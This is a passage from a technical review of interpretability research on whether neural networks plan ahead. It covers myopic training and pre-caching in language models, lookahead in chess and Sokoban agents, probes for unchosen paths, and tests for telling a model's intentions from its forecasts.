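A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 per cent gives 4.6. The training algorithm computes the gradient, which lists how the total loss would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

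The hidden state at position 10 affects the prediction of token 11. Later positions can attend to that state, so it also affects the predictions of tokens 12, 13 and beyond. If the model predicts token 18 badly and a different state at position 10 would have helped, the error signal passes back through attention to the weights that computed that state. Every position uses the same weights, but let θ_i stand for their use at position i. Each position then contributes two terms to the gradient:

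∇L = Σ_i [∇_{θ_i} L_i + Σ_{j>i} ∇_{θ_i} L_j]

The first term improves the prediction of the next token, and the second improves predictions of later tokens. Next-token training can therefore reward a model for preparing for those later predictions.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for hidden states that help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless for the next word but useful for later ones. Breadcrumbs are features computed for the next word that also happen to help with later words. After the line about fright, the next word is "and". Storing a rhyme sound doesn't help predict "and", so it would be pre-caching. The fearful mood may help predict every word in the line, including "night", so it could be a breadcrumb.

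Neither term shows whether a feature represents the past or the future. A rhyme sound kept for later use is pre-cached, but it still records a word the model has already read. The second term directly teaches memory and forecasting, because it rewards the model for preparing to predict words in existing text, which the model did not choose.

### Training without the backward signal

Wu and colleagues devised myopic training, which removes the second term. The model can still attend to earlier positions, but the training algorithm treats the states there as fixed. It never adjusts the weights to make an earlier state more useful later on. The resulting weights θ̃ satisfy this condition:

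θ̃ = the θ that minimises Σ_i L_i(past states from θ̃, present state from θ)

The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary model. If the gap is close to zero, breadcrumbs are enough for good predictions, while a large gap means good performance depends on pre-caching.

To check that a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues invented a task that rewards it. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The correct answer is:

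y_n = x_n, if z_n = 0

y_n = sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10}), if z_n = 1

The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, but it may be part of any of the next ten. A model that pre-caches can compute one sine at each position in its first layer, then add up ten stored sines in its second. Without pre-caching, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once from the raw numbers.

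The table shows the losses of two-layer transformers on this task, divided by p. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At p = 0.3, the ordinary model solves the task almost perfectly, while the myopic model does barely better than always answering zero. The ordinary model learns to pre-cache even at p = 0.01, where there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten answers requires a given sine.

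Linear probes found sin(10x_n) in the ordinary model's state after the first layer. The model must have computed this value, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation, so a linear probe could not compute the sine itself. Probes on couplets, by contrast, could learn to link "fright" with "night" even if the model had not. Training has made the state useful for the future, but the state has no content about the future, because the stored value depends only on a number the model has already received and the later numbers are random.

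### A small gap in ordinary language

Wu and colleagues then trained small language models using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A model that could not use earlier positions scored 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, although its training had not encouraged it to prepare that context for later use.

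An ordinary model could do a lot of pre-caching and still show a small gap, since it might give up accuracy on the next token to gain accuracy later. To measure how much it gives up, Wu and colleagues trained another model to predict only the next token, using earlier states supplied by the finished ordinary model. This model's loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02.

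The same GPT-2 design relied much more on pre-caching when it learned to multiply. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99 per cent of the time and the myopic model 26 per cent. Padding the numbers with zeros gave the ordinary model extra positions in which to compute, and its accuracy improved, but the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39 to 5 per cent on pairs of five-digit numbers. The size of the gap in accuracy depends on the task as well as the model.

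Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters using both ordinary and myopic training, and the gap between the two widened with each increase in size from 70 million parameters upwards. This fits the rhyme studies in which larger models planned more. But the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training, so the experiment measures how much myopic training disrupts a finished model. A large model trained myopically from the start might learn other ways to do the same work. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

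In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) examined whether predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for space in the same hidden state. They inserted an extra token after every ordinary one. The model makes its prediction at the extra token, and only nearby later positions can attend to it. The states at ordinary tokens remain available to all later positions, so they can specialise in information for later use. This design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes tested, and the gap grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

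Part of that advantage comes from the extra computation. Monea and colleagues also tested a version with the same additional token in which one state still did both jobs. The separated design beat it by about 0.02 at every size, so competition between the two jobs does seem to hurt performance, but the effect did not grow with size. They also count storing a plain record of earlier text as preparing state, so a model could benefit from the separation without planning anything.

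### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

The myopia gap describes a whole model, but an overseer usually wants to know about a particular feature. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) develops a method for single features. It also identifies an origin of features that Wu and colleagues had not considered, which it calls circuit sharing. Because every position uses the same weights, a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it has no use.

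Their method starts with one hidden state h, at layer k and position i. They compute the gradient of each loss twice, once normally and once with the error signal blocked at h. The block does not change the model's predictions, so any difference between the two gradients must have passed through h. If L_j^stop is the loss at position j with the block in place, the three parts are:

direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^stop

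pre-cached = Σ_{j>i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^stop)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^stop, over all positions j

The direct part reflects h's effect on the next prediction. The pre-cached part reflects its effect on later predictions through attention. The shared part does not pass through h, but it changes h by changing the common weights.

In an invented example for a single weight, the next prediction contributes 5 to the gradient normally and 2 with the block, so the direct part is 3. Later predictions contribute 4 normally and 3 with the block, so the pre-cached part is 1. Earlier predictions contribute 1 either way. The shared part is the total with the block, 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The direct, pre-cached and shared parts add up to the full gradient, 3 + 1 + 6 = 10.

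To connect these parts to a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model, find the feature's direction w with a probe, and then repeat the whole training run with the same starting weights and data. At each step they measure how far the feature still is from its final value:

R = ½ (w · h_now − w · h_final)²

The influence of a gradient part G is the dot product ∇R · G. It is positive if that part's update moves the feature closer to its final form. Summing a part's influence over all of training gives its share in producing the feature.

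The first test of these ideas was a toy task. The model sees ten random tokens and must then produce the tokens that most often followed "A" among them. A two-layer transformer can solve this by recording at each position whether the previous token was "A", then looking up the positions where it was. This record does not help predict the next random token. Ordinary models got the first answer right 99 per cent of the time, and myopic models only 76 per cent. Giving the model separate weights for the random tokens and the answers, which prevents circuit sharing between them, did not reduce accuracy. In an easier task, where the model only had to find the most frequent token, myopic models with shared weights also succeeded.

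### Othello squares that do not affect the next move

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move can change the colour of discs already there. Researchers trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves and found that its hidden states represented the board. Later work found this representation fragile, especially for distinguishing boards that allowed the same next moves.

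Rofin and colleagues trained a similar model on games of random legal moves. They called a square useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal next moves. Other squares are irrelevant to the next prediction but may matter later in the game. At every layer, probes recovered the useful squares better than the irrelevant ones, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The table shows 95 per cent confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient.

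| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The model learns them anyway because pre-caching and circuit sharing both have a positive influence. Circuit sharing seems to contribute more, so much of the model's knowledge of these squares may be a by-product of computing the same thing where it is useful. These figures cover only the 16 central squares in a single training run, and Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual squares as noisy.

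The contents of the board follow entirely from past moves, so a representation of an irrelevant square encodes the past, even though training on later predictions helped produce it. The model did not choose the moves it trained on, and because they were random, it could predict only which moves were legal. A feature can therefore form because it helps with later predictions and still represent only the past.

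Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. Myopic models learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as ordinary ones. The only feature that pre-caching influenced more than the direct signal did was how far through the story a token was, and this held only in the middle layers. That feature is a better candidate for preparation, since a model that recognises the end of a story can write a suitable ending, but it is not a plan for a particular word.

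The myopic story models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary ones. This gap of 0.76 is over six times the gap in GPT-2, a much larger model, so size alone does not determine it. The two research teams also seem to have blocked the signal at different points. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that produce the keys and values for attention. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting the signal after the keys and values, so the weights that produce them learn only from a token's attention to itself. Their myopic models may therefore have been worse at using earlier text as well as at preparing it for later use.

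### From training history to present use

Repeating a training run is too expensive for a large model, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at position i and measured how much the model's predictions changed at the next token and at later ones. If d_j is the change in the prediction of token j, their ratio is:

Q = (d_{i+2} + d_{i+3} + …) / d_{i+1}

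A feature with a Q of 0.1 mainly affects the next token, while one with a Q of 100 has most of its effect later. Among 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to over 13,000. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, and a feature for class and method definitions in programs scored highest. Features related to code or formal structure were over-represented at both extremes.

Rofin and colleagues then tested whether the features with delayed effects are the ones that make later tokens predictable. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a hidden state, and measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the map used most. This alignment correlated negatively with Q at every distance, so features with mainly delayed effects contributed less to predicting later tokens than features with mainly immediate effects. Rofin and colleagues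 regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that lookahead in language models does not come from implicit planning.

The result does undermine a common inference, because the information that lets a probe predict a token several places ahead probably did not arise as preparation for that token. But the broader conclusion goes too far. A feature can be important for later text without identifying any particular later token. For example, a model that has opened a bracket must eventually close it, but knowing this does little to predict the token three places later. A correlation across thousands of features could also miss a few that do carry plans, and ordinary text may rarely require planning. Nainani and colleagues also found that Gemma 2 2B improvised its rhyme in the carrot couplet, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemma-3-27B.

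Q describes what a feature does in the finished model. Rofin and colleagues show that Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only near the final weights and assuming the model fits its data perfectly. A feature may have arisen through the direct signal and acquired a delayed use later in training.

A feature's origin does not determine its present use. The "rabbit" features in Haiku may have developed because they helped the model predict rhymes in poems written by people. When Haiku writes its own couplet, the same features help produce the word "rabbit", which makes them an intention in the thin sense. Conversely, a feature may have developed because it reduced the loss on later tokens, yet have no effect in a given couplet, perhaps because attention to the previous line already supplies the rhyme. Only an intervention on the trained model can establish what the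 feature does in that couplet.

### When next-token training fails to teach lookahead

Even when a backward signal is available, a model may learn a shortcut that makes the signal useless. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a simple case that Bachmann and Nagarajan first studied in 2024. A star graph has several arms leading out from a centre, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Only the first step requires lookahead, because it commits the model to an arm.

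During training, the model is given the correct path so far whenever it predicts the next point. Once it has the first point on the correct arm, it can find the rest by following the connections one at a time. It learns this shortcut quickly, after which predicting those later points no longer trains it to find the correct arm. With two arms, accuracy stays at 50 per cent. Models that had to predict several tokens at once learned the task, and next-token training began to work on a binary tree, where the shortcut is not available. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training the model to predict its own next hidden state also solves the problem.

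### Learning from the model's own output

Reinforcement learning changes the source of the text. The model writes an answer and receives a reward, often only at the end, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. An early token can therefore earn credit for a good ending that it helped to bring about. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare the usual objective with a short-sighted one. At step i, with reward r_i and a discount γ between 0 and 1, training favours the action that maximises:

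ordinary: r_i + expected value of (γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …)

short-sighted: r_i

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control all its later states and rewards under the ordinary objective, but not under the short-sighted one. They note that agents trained on immediate rewards can still behave in far-sighted ways, just as models trained on next-token prediction write coherent paragraphs. Their notion of short-sightedness also differs from that of Wu and colleagues, because a single step in their setup may be a whole answer, and the model could plan a rhyme within it.

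*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical evidence that rewarding only the outcome can teach a method with many steps. It proves that a one-layer transformer trained to follow a path through a graph, and rewarded only for the final answer, learns to write out the path one point at a time, provided that the training data contain enough short examples. Without those examples, learning becomes infeasible. However, a model that writes down each step may need no hidden representation of where the path ends.

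Comparisons of models before and after further training are suggestive. Dong and colleagues predicted properties of a coming answer better from the hidden states of fine-tuned models than from those of base models, which have learned only from next-token prediction. Nainani and colleagues had classified the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B as planning on 13 programming tasks and improvising on 11. When they tested the base model on the same tasks, it solved all the improvisation tasks but only 7 of the planning tasks.

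The base model did plan in some of the tasks it failed. For the formula containing (n + 2), its features promoted both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct program. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but does not create the ability to plan. The sample is small, though, and they chose only tasks the tuned model could solve, which favours that model. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other fine-tuning.

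*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides further evidence for this. Adding features associated with reinforcement learning to a base model's hidden states recovered about 80 per cent of the improvement from training. Reinforcement learning may therefore work mainly by making the model use its existing representations more. If so, a representation that began as a forecast of other people's text could become an intention with little change in its content. Researchers could test this by rewarding one copy of a model for its own rhymes, training another on human couplets, and patching the activations at the line break in both.

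Reinforcement learning can also weaken anticipation. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a spoken-language agent that can start looking up information before the user has finished a request. Before reinforcement learning, it did this in every episode. After training with a reward that depended on the quality of the result but not on when the agent acted, it did so in only 21 per cent, even though performance improved on everything the reward measured. The released version started early in 61 per cent of episodes, typically by three seconds.

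## Future moves in games and mazes, including moves not chosen

The rules of chess define every possible continuation, and some positions have a single best line of play, so researchers can specify the move after next and test whether a network represents it. They have no single correct ending to look for when a model writes a couplet, because many endings are acceptable.

Games also provide a natural baseline, because many game-playing networks receive the whole board as input, whereas the Othello model had to work it out from a list of moves. A researcher can train one probe to predict the future move from the board and another to predict it from the network's hidden states. If the hidden-state probe does much better, the network has done some of the computation needed to find the move. As with a text prefix, a strong enough program could still predict the same move from the board alone.

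### The third move of a chess puzzle

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves, without the search. They adapted it to receive only the current position, so its hidden states could not contain a memory of earlier moves. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one hidden state per square in each layer, and every square can attend to every other.

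Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of the network does not. This removes many positions that can be solved by recognizing a simple pattern.

For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice much more than the weaker network's. They then copied the hidden state of one square from the changed position into the original and measured the drop in the log odds of the best move, log(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the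 other 61 squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. Setting only the weight between these two destinations to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero.

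Some of Leela's heads attend along the paths of a particular piece, so a "rook head" links squares that a rook could move between. In puzzles with more than three moves, Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's destination square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The piece had not yet reached that square, so the network was apparently computing what the piece would do from there. This makes it less likely that the square matters because of something already on the board, such as a weakness near the king.

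They also trained a probe to identify the third move's destination. Given the first move's destination t, it scores each square y by comparing two hidden states:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

U and V are learned matrices and c is a constant. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. The random copy passes on the contents of the board in scrambled form, so it is a rough baseline for what a probe can predict from the board alone. A classifier designed to read the raw board might do better than 15 per cent, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the probe.

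*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested moves further ahead. Patching the fifth move's destination square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's destination had only a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one on a random network. The layer-12 head also carried information back from the fifth move when the pieces moved in a similar pattern, which suggests that the network reuses this mechanism at different look-ahead depths.

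A probe could identify the destination squares of the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no clear effect on Leela's choice. This may be because the replies in these puzzles are usually obvious, or because hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. The probe result alone would have suggested that the network used the opponent's moves in the same way as its own.

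### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning on 8 × 8 levels with four boxes. "Model-free" means that the agent was built without a separate component for predicting the results of its actions.

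For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a fifth option. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Researchers can assign these labels only after watching the rest of the level, so the labels are entirely about the future. The smallest probes used the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for one square. Baseline probes used the raw board instead.

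Bush and colleagues compared the probes by their average F1 score across the five labels, because "never" is so common that a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting it. The probes on hidden states did far better than the baselines. Widening the input from one square to a 3 × 3 patch helped the board-only probes considerably but barely helped the hidden-state probes, so the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

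However, the board-only probes received at most nine squares, while the network's numbers for one square can depend on the whole board. Those numbers would therefore have an advantage even if the network only summarised distant walls and boxes. A baseline given all 64 squares would be a stricter test.

For this reason, Bush and colleagues require evidence beyond the probes that the agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. The decoded directions often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the path first followed an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, then changed to a longer one that worked. When the researchers altered the internal representation of a plan, they could steer the agent to form and carry out a different one. The representation is therefore an intention in the thin sense.

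In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead and affected its behaviour. The plan became longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes paced in circles at the start, which gave it more time to compute before an irreversible push. Training rewarded this behaviour.

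In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism. Some channels of the hidden state each represent a direction, and a high value at a square means a box there will move in that direction. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend these values to neighbouring squares.

In an invented example, a box stands on square 2 of a row and its target is square 5. The network marks "push right" on square 2 and extends the path forwards to square 3. It also works back from the target, starting with a mark on square 4, until the two paths meet. A wall on square 4 would produce a negative value there and stop the path. The kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a model of the game, even though the agent's designers did not build one in. This account is much more specific than a successful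 probe result because it explains how the network constructs the future path from the present board.

### Moves a chess network finds but does not play

A planner that compares options has to represent moves it will not make. In Kay and colleagues' study of rats, neural activity representing the unchosen arm of the maze could have been a memory of the rat's last visit there. The chess network Leela receives only the current position, so any representation of a second line of play cannot be a memory of this kind.

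Cruz searched more than four million puzzles for positions where Leela had no clear preference between two first moves and the continuation of each was clear. About 600 met all the conditions. Patching activations at the destination square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if the network compared the two lines. But the effects varied between types of puzzle, and Cruz acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could also explain the results.

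Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined cases where Leela represents the right line but plays something else. They adapted the logit lens to read a choice of move from every layer, and found puzzles where a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. They call these forgotten puzzles. When they repeated the lookahead tests on 8,648 of them, a probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles Leela solved. In one forgotten puzzle, setting the same layer-12 attention weight to zero reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so the lookahead was helping that move, but not enough for Leela to play it.

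Most forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play, so they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. With steering, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering made its play bolder in general. A recovered solution therefore does not prove that the network had already found that move and then suppressed it.

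### How far ahead, and how many paths?

Language models can also be trained on tasks with exactly defined futures. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers to write sentences in an artificial grammar and to find paths through graphs. They measured how much information different parts of the computation shared, rather than training a probe to predict a chosen target.

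Estimating mutual information between hundreds of thousands of numbers is impractical, so they first compressed the hidden states. An encoder turns a block of states into a vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A decoder tries to reconstruct the states from that entry, and training reduces the error. Each block thus ends up with a single code. The researchers count how often code a for the prefix occurs with code b for a later token, and compute:

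I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose each side has two equally common codes. The two sides' codes share 0.53 bits of information if they match 90 per cent of the time, and none if they are unrelated. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each result by the largest in the same comparison, because the absolute values depend on the compression.

In the grammar task, the prefix shared the most information with the state that determined the next token, and about a fifth as much with the state ten tokens later. The pattern was different in path-finding, where the model read a shuffled list of connections and had to write a route from node 1 to node 2, such as 1 9 5 2. Before it began to write, its states shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. For routes with four intermediate nodes, the shared information also stayed fairly high along the route.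 The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

This may not take much planning. The graphs never have side branches at the goal, so in the short task only two nodes connect to it, one on each correct route. A model could narrow the second intermediate node to these two by looking up the connections that contain the goal, "2". The start can have more connections, because decoy routes and side branches can also begin there.

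Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied unused routes in graphs that the model had solved. They compared the correct route the model had not written with a decoy of the same length that never reached the goal. The routes shared no intermediate nodes. The table shows the information the prefix states shared with the unused route, divided by the information they shared with the decoy.

| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
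|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the model's states hold more information about routes that reach the goal than about decoys, and this includes the route the model does not write. The ratios do not show how much information the states hold, since 0.076 bits against 0.01 gives the same ratio as 7.6 against 1. Looking up the goal's neighbours could also produce this result, because it would identify half of the intermediate nodes on a short correct route and none on a decoy. On a long route it would identify only a quarter, which fits the lower ratios. The researchers did not change the unused route's representation to see whether the model's choice depended on it, so the result is evidence that the model represents the alternative, but not that it compares the two routes.

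### A failed probe and two redesigns

Sion's preprint *Before the Choice* (November 2026) shows how a search for unchosen paths can go wrong. Google's Gemma-4-31B read a set of rules for moving between states, some of which ended in rewards, and had to choose action A or B. The preprint tested whether the model's hidden state just before the answer contained the path that would have followed the action it did not choose.

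The first problem appeared before Sion had recorded any hidden states. The original target was the final state of the unchosen path. In all 300 pilot worlds, this was the state with the smallest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any path. Sion changed the target to the second state on the unchosen path, to be picked from six candidates.

The first probe identified 2.0 per cent of pairs correctly, which was no better than random guessing (1/36, or 2.8 per cent) and far below the text baseline (19.5 per cent). This is only weak evidence that Gemma doesn't represent the unchosen path, because the probe also could not reliably identify states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. The probe compared the hidden state with fixed vectors for the candidates' arbitrary names, and it had not learned to connect the two.

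In exploratory work, Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the model's hidden states at each name in the prompt. The probe then got 68.8 per cent of pairs right. But there were only two states at the second step, one on each path, so a decoder could identify the chosen one and infer the other. A decoder that did this scored 81.8 per cent. The probe's success could therefore have come entirely from information about the path the model was going to take.

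The third design removed this shortcut. The unchosen path split into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Sion made pairs of worlds in which these continuations swapped roles while the model's choice stayed the same. The rules that differed came after both names in the prompt, so the hidden states at the names were identical in the two worlds.

Let z be everything that stays constant across a pair, including the choice and the states at the names. Let u and u′ be the correct answers in the two worlds, and g a decoder that receives only z. Sion's limit of 50 per cent for such a decoder then follows in three lines:

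1. z is the same in both worlds, so g gives the same answer, g(z), in both.

2. u ≠ u′, so g(z) can equal at most one of them.

3. g is therefore right in at most one world out of two, and its average accuracy over all pairs is at most 1/2.

A decoder that guesses at random has the same limit on average, provided its guesses do not depend on which world it is in. In Sion's experiment, the probe also received the hidden state just before the answer, which could differ between the worlds. Accuracy reliably above 50 per cent would have meant that this state contributed useful information. But it would not have shown that the model had followed the path forwards, because the rules also differed between the worlds and the model could have worked backwards from the reward.

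The probe scored 52.1 per cent (p = 0.18), which was not clearly above 50, although this time it had passed two sensitivity checks. It identified the first state on the chosen path among twelve candidates 88.6 per cent of the time, and the correct continuation of that path 75.6 per cent of the time. An earlier version had scored only 39.9 per cent on the first check, and Sion had treated its failure on the unchosen path as inconclusive.

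Even with a more sensitive probe, a null result is not evidence that the information was absent. The 95 per cent interval ran from 48.0 to 55.7 per cent, which is consistent with a small effect. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 groups of related worlds would have only a 35 per cent chance of detecting an effect of roughly the observed size, and decided not to run it.

The probe was also simple and read only one layer at one position. The model could have represented the continuation elsewhere, or in a format that this probe could not use. If the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues holds for Gemma, some decoder could in principle tell the worlds apart, but the experiment tested only whether the difference was easy to decode.

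The probe's accuracy rose to 70.3 per cent when the differing rules came before the names in the prompt. A decoder that used only the states at the names scored 44.5 per cent, so the probe seems to have needed the state before the answer as well. Sion made this comparison after seeing the data, and it does not separate information about the unchosen path from other effects of the changed rules.

These results are compatible with those of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. They trained small models on millions of graphs where either route was a correct answer, so representing both could help. Gemma had to choose the better action, and after that the exact states along the other path made no difference to its answer. Also, one study examined internal states from across the whole prefix, while the other examined a single position just before the choice.

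## Telling an intention from a forecast

A language model predicts the next token at every position in its context, including in text it did not write. While it reads a user's message, it predicts the user's next word, and while it reads a quoted poem, it predicts the poet's next rhyme. The sampling procedure does not use these predictions, but once the model's turn begins, it turns predictions of the same kind into text. A representation of the upcoming rhyme "night" could therefore be a forecast when the model is reading a poem and an intention when it is writing one.

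If anything that steers the output counts as an intention, then every prediction a model makes of its own next token is one, because the sampler draws the token from that prediction. Stricter criteria from psychology and philosophy suggest further tests.

### Four marks of an intention

In the taxonomy that Szpunar and colleagues published in 2014, simulation constructs a specific representation of a future event, prediction estimates how likely an outcome is, intention sets a goal, and planning organises the steps towards it. After the line about fright, composing a possible second line would be simulation, giving "night" a probability of 44 per cent would be prediction, settling on "night" would be intention, and arranging "dawn would end the" in front of it would be planning. Sion treats the four as related categories that need not occur in sequence. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum*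 points out that Szpunar and colleagues expected the taxonomy to need revision.

The taxonomy names the kinds of future thinking but doesn't explain how to recognise an intention in a hidden state. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account from the 1980s is more helpful because it describes what intentions do. Someone who intends to run a marathon has made a commitment, which tends to persist unless a reason arises to reconsider it. The commitment also guides further reasoning, so the runner has to work out how to train and rules out a holiday on the day of the race. Bratman contrasts intentions with foreseen side effects. The runner may be certain of wearing down a pair of shoes without intending to, and if the shoes turned out to be indestructible, would not look for another way to ruin them. People can also forecast anyone's behaviour, but they can normally intend only their own actions.

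| Mark | Test | Result expected of a forecast | Result expected of an intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the output | Change the representation but not the text | Later text stays the same | Later text changes to match |
| Persistence | Force an unexpected word | The representation changes to fit the new text | Later text returns to the original goal |
| Adjustment of means | Block the usual wording | No search for another route | A new route to the same ending |
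| Restriction to own actions | Give the same words to another speaker | Same representation, same effects | Different effects in the model's own turn |

### Control before the first word

Interventions have shown that a representation can control a later word. For example, suppressing the "rabbit" features at a line break changed how Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the next line. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds cases in which the model had a free choice. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the Jacobian lens, which interprets a hidden state by its average effect on later output, showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model named rugby. Across 14 such categories, the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs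 on 88 per cent of trials. But the lens reading came immediately before the answer, where forecasting the next word and choosing it coincide.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looked for a choice that a model makes before it starts to answer. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. They compared the base model, which is trained to predict text, with the post-trained version, which is trained further to act as an assistant. In every domain, the post-trained model's answers covered fewer topics, and more of them were about the most common one. The researchers conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before its first word.

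Answers that vary little are weak evidence of commitment, because a forecaster would be just as confident about a predictable writer. All 50 answers come after the same hidden states, so where the answers differ in topic, those states did not determine the topic.

### Forcing an unexpected word

The simplest disturbance is to make the model continue from a token it would not have chosen. Hanna and Ameisen did this with the descriptions in which an early representation of "accountant" helps select "an". They supplied the wrong article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is a", and checked whether the model still produced the expected noun. The best models did so 30 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with over 80 per cent for models with more than 4 billion parameters when given the correct article. Chance is close to zero because the noun could have been almost any word. Hanna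 and Ameisen suggest that a model may plan so strongly for a word that it writes it even when the result is ungrammatical.

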